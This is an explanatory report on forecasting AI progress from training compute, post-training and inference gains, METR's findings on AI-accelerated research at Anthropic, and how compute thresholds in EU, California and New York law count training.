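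Epoch AI's Direct Approach (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) relies most heavily on pretraining laws. It asks how much compute would produce a model whose writing a judge could not tell from a person's over the length of, say, a scientific paper. The avoidable part of a model's loss, $\Delta$, is also the average evidence per token that separates human text from the model's. An ideal judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units of evidence, or about

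$$k \approx \frac{4.6}{\Delta}$$

tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's $\Delta$ is about 0.15, so 31 tokens would be enough. For a 10,000-token paper, $\Delta$ would have to be about 330 times smaller. Since it falls with the 0.18 power of compute, that takes about $5 \times 10^{37}$ FLOP. Human judges need more text than an ideal one, and Barnett and Besiroglu include a factor for this. If people need 50 times as much text, the answer drops to about $2 \times 10^{28}$. They treat the result as an upper bound, because a model could do a scientist's work without imitating a scientist's prose perfectly. It contains no term for tools or longer reasoning, which could both make a model useful well before its text passes the test.

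Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, counted post-training separately in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that compute and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, then added "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that keep a model from using what it knows. His examples are RL on human preferences, chain of thought, tools and scaffolds. He expected unhobbling to arrive in steps and to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues. He also thought that learning to use four orders of magnitude more inference compute might be equivalent to about three orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, which is close to the trade-off Jones measured in Hex.

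### Forecasts that start from results

METR's time horizon avoids the problem of how to count gains made after pretraining, because METR tests finished models in a scaffold and their scores already include any gains from post-training. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three benchmarks to build a six-year trend, because no single one had tasks both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR then projected the trend forward.

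Extrapolating a trend in results assumes that enhancements will continue at their past average rate, so it can't predict a change in that rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from three- to fourfold a year, which was about as fast as training compute. Extending a 3.5-fold annual trend for two years would have predicted a 12-fold rise, while the newer rate gives a 100-fold rise. Horizon-based forecasts can therefore miss a change in trend, as compute-based forecasts can. However, forecasters who track horizons can detect the change sooner, because it shows in the next model's score. The horizon also depends heavily on the token budget, so a trend measured at one budget may not hold at another.

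### The argument for forecasts that are too low

The complaint against compute-based forecasts has this form:

1. The forecasts hold gains after pretraining fixed or let them grow smoothly.
2. The actual gains are large and arrive unevenly.
3. Therefore the forecasts are wrong, and they predict too little capability too late.

The first statement is a completely accurate description of the Direct Approach and a fairly accurate one of Cotra's report. Davidson's model is smooth but allows software progress to accelerate. The statement doesn't describe Aschenbrenner's forecast at all, because he expected steps and added them by hand.

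There is good evidence that the gains are large. Epoch AI estimated that the step to reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, and most of the estimates in the 2023 survey were more than fivefold. The gains certainly vary between tasks. It is less clear whether they are uneven over time, because many small enhancements can add up to a smooth trend even if each arrives suddenly.

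The conclusion doesn't follow, because a smooth forecast is too low in general only if its smooth term is smaller than the average gain. Uneven gains make the forecast too low just after a breakthrough and possibly too high before the next. A forecaster who sets $g_a$ from benchmark history has probably already counted some enhancements, because the models in that history had ordinary post-training. A separate allowance for unhobbling could then count the same gains twice. A forecaster who sets $g_a$ from pretraining loss has counted none of them, so that forecast will be too low.

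It also matters whether an enhancement raises capability once or speeds up its growth. The table uses the twelvefold yearly growth from above and compares a single tenfold gain today with a doubling of the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year.

| Effective compute still needed | Years, no change | Years, one tenfold gain | Years, doubled pace of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
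| 1,000 times | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion times | 8.3 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

The one-off gain brings every date forward by eleven months, a small error next to the seventeen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. The faster pace brings the nearest target forward by about ten months and the farthest by two and a half years. A forecaster who missed the move to reasoning models therefore made a small error if the move brought a one-off gain, but one that grows for more distant targets if it sped up progress.

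### GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-5

OpenAI's releases allow something close to a comparison between scaling pretraining and adding RL. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest pretraining effort, at about ten times the scale of GPT-4 by Ord's figure. It set no record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 both set records on the index, although RL added little to the cost of training them.

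Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. Every earlier numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers used to spend only about 1% as much on post-training as on pretraining, and reasoning techniques then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. A developer that had paid \$200 million for pretraining and \$2 million for post-training could get the same result for \$20 million and \$2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark.

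OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it chose not to because of time pressure. RL on a larger model needs more compute for every experiment, more good training problems and more time, and competitors were already ahead in programming. The episode shows that an improvement requiring less compute and time was available first, and it is only weak evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped being worthwhile.

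In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025, and the leading score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25%. They write that these gains came largely without larger training runs.

A forecast based on the training compute these models actually used would have predicted much less capability than they showed. But a forecaster in 2023 wouldn't have known how much compute they would use. Epoch AI notes that the compute in the very largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, while most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A forecaster who assumed fivefold annual growth would have expected $5^{2.5} \approx 56$ times GPT-4's compute. That forecast would have overestimated compute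 by a factor of about 19 or more, and underestimated what developers got from each FLOP by a factor of perhaps 10. Because these errors partly cancel, a compute-based forecast from 2023 may have been roughly right about capability in 2025, but for the wrong reasons. A forecast that corrected only for post-training would have been too high.

The definition of training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about \$5 billion in 2024 to about \$9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A larger model may also generate training material for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total.

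### Jump or steeper slope

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also finds that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024. The index seems to have sped up five months before the event that should explain it, OpenAI's release of the first version of o1 in September 2024.

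The two dates can be compatible. Suppose the index rose 8 points a year before reasoning models and 15 points a year after them, and that the first reasoning model also brought a one-off jump of 3 points in September 2024. A fitted trend made of two connected lines has no way to represent a jump. To reach the higher scores, the steeper line has to start earlier. Extended backwards, it crosses the old line

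$$\frac{3}{15-8} \approx 0.43 \text{ years}$$

before the jump, or in April 2024. The numbers are invented, but they show that a date fitted in this way says little about the month in which something changed.

The break in early 2024 may have other causes. In the discussion under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant points to the publication of GRPO that year, which enabled RL with checkable answers, and wonders whether laboratories had also begun cleaning their data better. The same participant thinks the break could plausibly have come as late as mid-2024. Both causes, if right, concern how developers train rather than how much compute they use.

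For each of four measures of progress, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for later models, mainly over the following six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. On three measures (the index, the time horizon and a collection of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

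There seems to have been both a jump and a steeper slope, but the evidence for the steeper slope is weaker. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a growth rate. Those curves differ little over six months but enormously over five years. The steeper line also covers a period when developers were multiplying RL compute from almost nothing, which they can't do for long once it is a large part of the training budget. If the slope depends on that growth, it should flatten when the growth stops.

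On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their RL on that setting. Only a year of its data predates reasoning models, so a modest break could easily go unnoticed. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

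### METR's work inside Anthropic

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025, with a different cause. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They had access to internal figures on pretraining, RL, training compute and unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

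METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and says its scores aren't directly comparable to the public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR puts this ratio at 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

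METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that this use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add, Anthropic without AI assistance would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

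Training compute can keep growing at its old rate and contribute as much to progress as before, but the finding is that something else changed. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, explains why METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. METR reasoned that, with diminishing returns and a dependence on compute, progress could speed up much only if some other input grew remarkably fast.

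Research assistance could plausibly be that input. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month. These agents use inference compute, which is not counted in the compute of a final training run. METR found that Anthropic's staff use the models mainly as assistants, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

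The evidence is seriously limited because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gains came from pretraining, RL or something else, which is what a critic of compute-based forecasts most needs to know.

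The estimated size of the effect also depends on the method. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. The gap between 12 and 2 suggests that much of the time employees reported saving was spent waiting for something else or wasn't saved at all.

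If METR is right, its finding counts against forecasts with a fixed rate of algorithmic progress, such as Cotra's, and in favour of models like Davidson's, in which AI raises that rate. A compute-based framework could have anticipated this acceleration if it had not held that rate constant. Cotra, who now works at METR, commented that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more guarded, finding it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and agreeing that catastrophic risk from them was low.

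### Why forecasts could be too high

Forecasters can now easily make the opposite error. If they extrapolate the steep trend from 2024 to 2026, they are assuming that whatever made it steep will continue.

Ord doubts that forecasts based on pretraining compute miss capability. In a February 2026 exchange with Tremlett and his own readers, he estimated that compute scaling, which he considers the main force behind AI progress since 2020, would come to matter about half as much. He thinks the gains from scaling pretraining are already diminishing and that those from RL and inference will follow. He saw room for one more tenfold increase in RL compute before it matched pretraining, and perhaps another after that, so he expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He doesn't rule out a new method that restarts the process, which would make the long-run trend a series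 of stacked S-curves. He also expects researchers' ideas to matter more once compute matters less.

He also argues that RL works on tasks with checkable answers that companies care enough about to train on, so benchmarks now overstate progress on other tasks more than they did before reasoning models. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that METR's tasks resemble the work that laboratories train for. It adds that only 14 of them fell in the range that mattered for the best models of late 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's measured time horizon considerably. If these arguments are right, part of the gain that compute-based forecasts missed is improvement on the tests more than in general ability.

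Compute may also grow more slowly. *METR Time Horizons* points out that continued scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Its author's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though progress could instead speed up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate instead of fourfold a year, the million-fold target in the example would take 6.9 years to reach instead of 5.6.

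The public record so far shows no clear slowdown or acceleration in capability gains. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored about 130 in June 2024, GPT-5 about 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. The gains were about 18 points a year over the first period and 15 over the second. That difference is small given that the index's uncertainty interval for a single model can be seven points wide.

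METR's doubling appears only when the data include the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi considers the acceleration real and alarming, but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend.

### The case that pretraining still sets the limits

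Claude Mythos Preview is also the best recent argument that forecasters should keep tracking pretraining compute. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 on its internal index, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos scored nearly 6 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but weaker model, scored about 1 point above it. If Anthropic had found a better way to post-train any model, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain, though he stresses that Mythos is a single data point.

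The RL experiments fit this view. In Yue's tests, base models given enough attempts solved nearly everything that their RL-trained versions could. In Shen's chess models, each tenfold increase in RL compute produced a larger gain when the model had more pretraining. If those results hold for large models, pretraining sets a model's potential, and post-training determines how much of it appears and when. A forecast from pretraining compute would then predict the eventual level of capability fairly well but its timing poorly, since a developer may leave potential unused for years and then realize it within months.

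The objection to this is that a model's potential isn't fixed. Chen's team found that training on problems the model had not yet solved could extend what it could solve, and RL has enabled tasks that, in Epoch AI's view, models couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its models from o1 to the GPT-5 series on one base model. If so, their progress shows at least that a base model's unused potential can be very large. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that training compute would return to its old growth rate once post-training took a large share of the budget, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI doesn't publish training compute, so outsiders can't easily check this.

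### How forecasters have done

Forecasts made without a compute model have also tended to be too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests, how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it 8.6% on average and the superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Both systems reasoned at great length before answering, which AI systems could hardly do when the forecasts were made. One surprising result can't show that the probabilities were wrong, but we would expect this kind of miss if forecasters overlook gains from post-training.

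Even people who followed the field professionally and knew about reasoning models were surprised in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The lowest speedup METR considers plausible, 1.3, is the top of Greenblatt's range. These forecasts accounted for AI assistance but underestimated its effect.

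## What happens to laws that use training compute as a threshold?

The European Union, California and New York each set a training compute threshold, measured in FLOP, in their laws on advanced AI. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model for serious risks or publishing a report about it. Legislatures may need years to change these thresholds, while forecasters can revise a compute trend as soon as it stops fitting the data.

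### Why lawmakers chose compute

A law meant to prevent harm has to identify risky models before people use them, and a developer knows a model's training compute earlier than almost anything else about it. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. Ten thousand chips that peak at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and run at half that speed take 23 days to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer has to reserve those chips in advance, so it can estimate the total before training starts.

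*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives further reasons for using training compute as a threshold. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much compute was used without seeing how a model works. High compute also means high spending, so the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply. Most importantly, more compute has generally produced more capable models. Heim and Koessler (2024) also called compute the most suitable metric in a paper with the same main title, though Heim is an author of both.

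Compute was a simpler measure when the EU drafted its law because pretraining accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute, 90% to 99% according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

### What the three laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

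The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model's training compute should generally include all compute that contributes to its capabilities before deployment. This covers fine-tuning and generating private training data, even data that the provider discards. If a model writes 100 solutions and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

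Providers need not count the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, training a reward model, or training a larger model that they distil into the final one. Their estimate may also be off by 30%, so a model reported at $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP might have taken $1.17 \times 10^{25}$.

When a provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the model's total. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large today.

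California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and counting rule, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires every developer above the threshold to publish a basic report on each new model. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone with a biological weapon.

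### One model under each law

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 90% of the compute that a threshold allows. It then uses half that amount on RL, and sells access with a setting that uses 100 times the usual number of tokens for each answer. Under the EU's threshold, pretraining uses $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and RL uses $4.5 \times 10^{24}$. Under the American laws, both figures are ten times larger.

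| Step | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| RL updates to the parameters | Count | Count |
| Generating the attempts used in RL | Counts, as private training data | Probably counts, as part of RL |
| Training a separate reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Testing before release | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| 100 times the tokens per answer | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

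The total compute is 1.35 times the threshold, so all three laws cover the model. The model passes the threshold once RL compute reaches a ninth of pretraining compute. In the EU, a developer that plans this much RL must include it in the estimate it makes before pretraining and notify the Commission within two weeks.

If the developer stopped RL at a tenth of pretraining compute, the total would be 99% of the threshold and none of the laws' compute tests would apply. RL can improve a model a great deal within that limit, since R1-Zero's RL used only a few percent of pretraining compute.

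The outcome also depends on who does the RL. If a second company adds it to someone else's model, using half as much compute as the original training, that company becomes the provider in the EU because it has used more than a third of the original compute. Under the guidelines, it should also count the compute used to train the parameters it started from, which seems to put its model at $1.35 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, above the threshold.

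But if the second company uses only a fifth of the original compute, the total is $1.08 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The company doesn't meet the one-third test, and the original provider has done nothing new. On this reading, nobody has to notify the Commission when another company's RL uses between a ninth and a third of the original compute. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third test is only indicative and the Act also lets it designate models below the threshold.

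New York's law may have a wider gap. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", which suggests that a company counts only its own. The second company's $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would then fall short of the threshold. But the wording is ambiguous, because the same law includes the original training run in the total. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are clearly outside the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A firm that builds a much better scaffold for another developer's model therefore takes on no duties under it.

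### Inference at deployment and inference in the laboratory

None of the laws counts the 100-fold inference budget. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could stop training-compute thresholds from working. His rule of thumb treats each tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so a hundredfold increase is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times the training compute. By this rule, the model trained with just under the EU threshold would perform like one trained with $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which also exceeds California's threshold.

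Ord gives the example of a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that performs like one trained with $10^{27}$ when it gets 10,000 times the inference compute. His range for the exchange rate puts the equivalent training compute between $10^{26}$ and $10^{28}$ FLOP, and even the lowest figure is well above the EU threshold. This holds only if the model can use that much inference productively. Ord accepts that many methods plateau before that point, and the gains are small on tasks that depend on knowledge. His argument is therefore strongest for work such as programming, mathematics and finding flaws in software.

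He argues that adding inference to the legal total wouldn't solve this, because a model's legal status would then depend partly on how people use it. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. He suggests a second, lower threshold, such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

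His analysis is partly reassuring. If each task takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks, and someone who steals such a model also has to pay for the inference. This limits large-scale use of the model, but it offers little protection against a single harmful project that someone is willing to spend a lot on. The protection also weakens quickly, because the price of a given level of performance falls severalfold each year.

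Developers can also use inference internally to produce better training data. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program for playing Go, learned by repeatedly imitating its own search. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. If a language model improved this way, much of the inference would count towards the EU threshold because it produced private training data. Ord worries that the Act requires oversight only once a company deploys a model, so a laboratory could make its best system far more capable without outsiders knowing.

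The Commission's guidelines, published a few months after the essay, only partly solve this problem. They call for notification before training ends and treat some internal uses, such as running a process essential to a customer service, as placing a model on the market. But the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and a training loop of this kind would run at that stage. New York's law goes further by covering anyone who has started to train a frontier model and requiring the largest developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

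### FLOP that count too little or not at all

Epoch AI wrote its article with staff at Google DeepMind, which has to comply with such laws, but the article's main points agree with the evidence on RL and scaffolds.

A training compute threshold counts every operation equally, however useful it is. OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, but it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% against 50% on the hardest MATH problems. Part of that gain came from longer reasoning. Epoch AI thinks spending the same extra compute on pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

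A law could give RL compute extra weight, but the right weight would keep falling because each FLOP of RL adds less capability as the total grows.

The EU also leaves out the compute that trained a distilled model's teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, so a developer could train a very large model privately, distil it and report a small total. New York's legislature first tried to prevent this by including models distilled from frontier models at a cost of more than \$5 million in its original law, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments dropped that provision and adopted California's definition.

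Tools and scaffolds improve a model without adding any training compute, so no method of counting training FLOP can capture their effect. Epoch AI therefore doubts that regular updates to the threshold would be enough. Lowering the threshold can compensate for more efficient pretraining, but not for a shift in gains from pretraining to other sources.

### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They see the threshold as a way to choose which models regulators should examine, with closer tests then used to find out what those models can do. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI also considers this goal reasonable, because the developers that spend the most on compute will probably continue to produce the most capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that thresholds remain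 useful for this first selection but can't be the only form of oversight.

The EU's law allows exceptions to its compute threshold in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can seek an exemption by presenting evidence that the model isn't among the most capable, but it can't cite its safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which brings it under the same rules. New York's definition of a frontier model depends entirely on a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

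A compute threshold has to cover the most capable models, and the EU's has probably done this better than the American one. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so most would have been above the EU threshold and below California's. The leading models may since have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, but developers rarely publish how much training compute they use.

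This counts against the advice of Erben's team to raise the EU threshold to $10^{26}$. They reason that the lower number covers too many older models for regulators to examine properly. That is a serious practical concern, but another of their proposals, setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run and reviewing it twice a year, would address it better. With GPT-4.5 at roughly $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the threshold would have been about $2 \times 10^{25}$. However, when someone trains a larger model, a moving threshold can stop covering an older one that is as dangerous as before.

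### Other triggers

Company size is the easiest alternative to apply, because accountants already audit revenue and it doesn't depend on how a model learns. California and New York use revenue above \$500 million to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. New York first used total compute spending above \$100 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But revenue is a poor guide to danger. The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a leading model and avoid the stricter rules. Both states also apply the test only to developers already above the compute threshold, so it can't catch a model that the compute test misses. A law based on size alone could catch such a model, but it would also cover large companies with harmless models.

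Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, and the EU Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, and the result depends on how well the tester elicits them. Using the results to set legal duties would make this worse, because a developer that tested its model badly would have fewer duties. Independent testers could reduce the problem, as could a proposal by Erben's team that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

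Total compute, including everything that customers use, would cover inference but measure mainly popularity. Ord's essay gives a rough formula for a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, that answers $d$ questions with $I$ tokens each:

$$C \approx ND + C_{\text{post-training}} + dNI$$

With $D = 10^{13}$ training tokens and $I = 1{,}000$ tokens per answer, deployment overtakes pretraining in total compute after ten billion answers, or about 30 billion if each training token takes three times the compute of a generated one. A popular homework assistant would reach that number. Someone who spent 10,000 times the usual tokens on one attempt to break into a computer network would add only ten million tokens, a millionth of the training text. Nobody can know the total before release, so it also lacks the main advantage of training compute.

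Regulators could instead oversee inference directly, for example by monitoring large deployments or verifying how much compute a customer uses. *Beyond Training* classifies these methods by how close they are to practical use. It finds that engineers are developing tools that have no legal framework, and that policy writers propose duties without saying which tools could enforce them.
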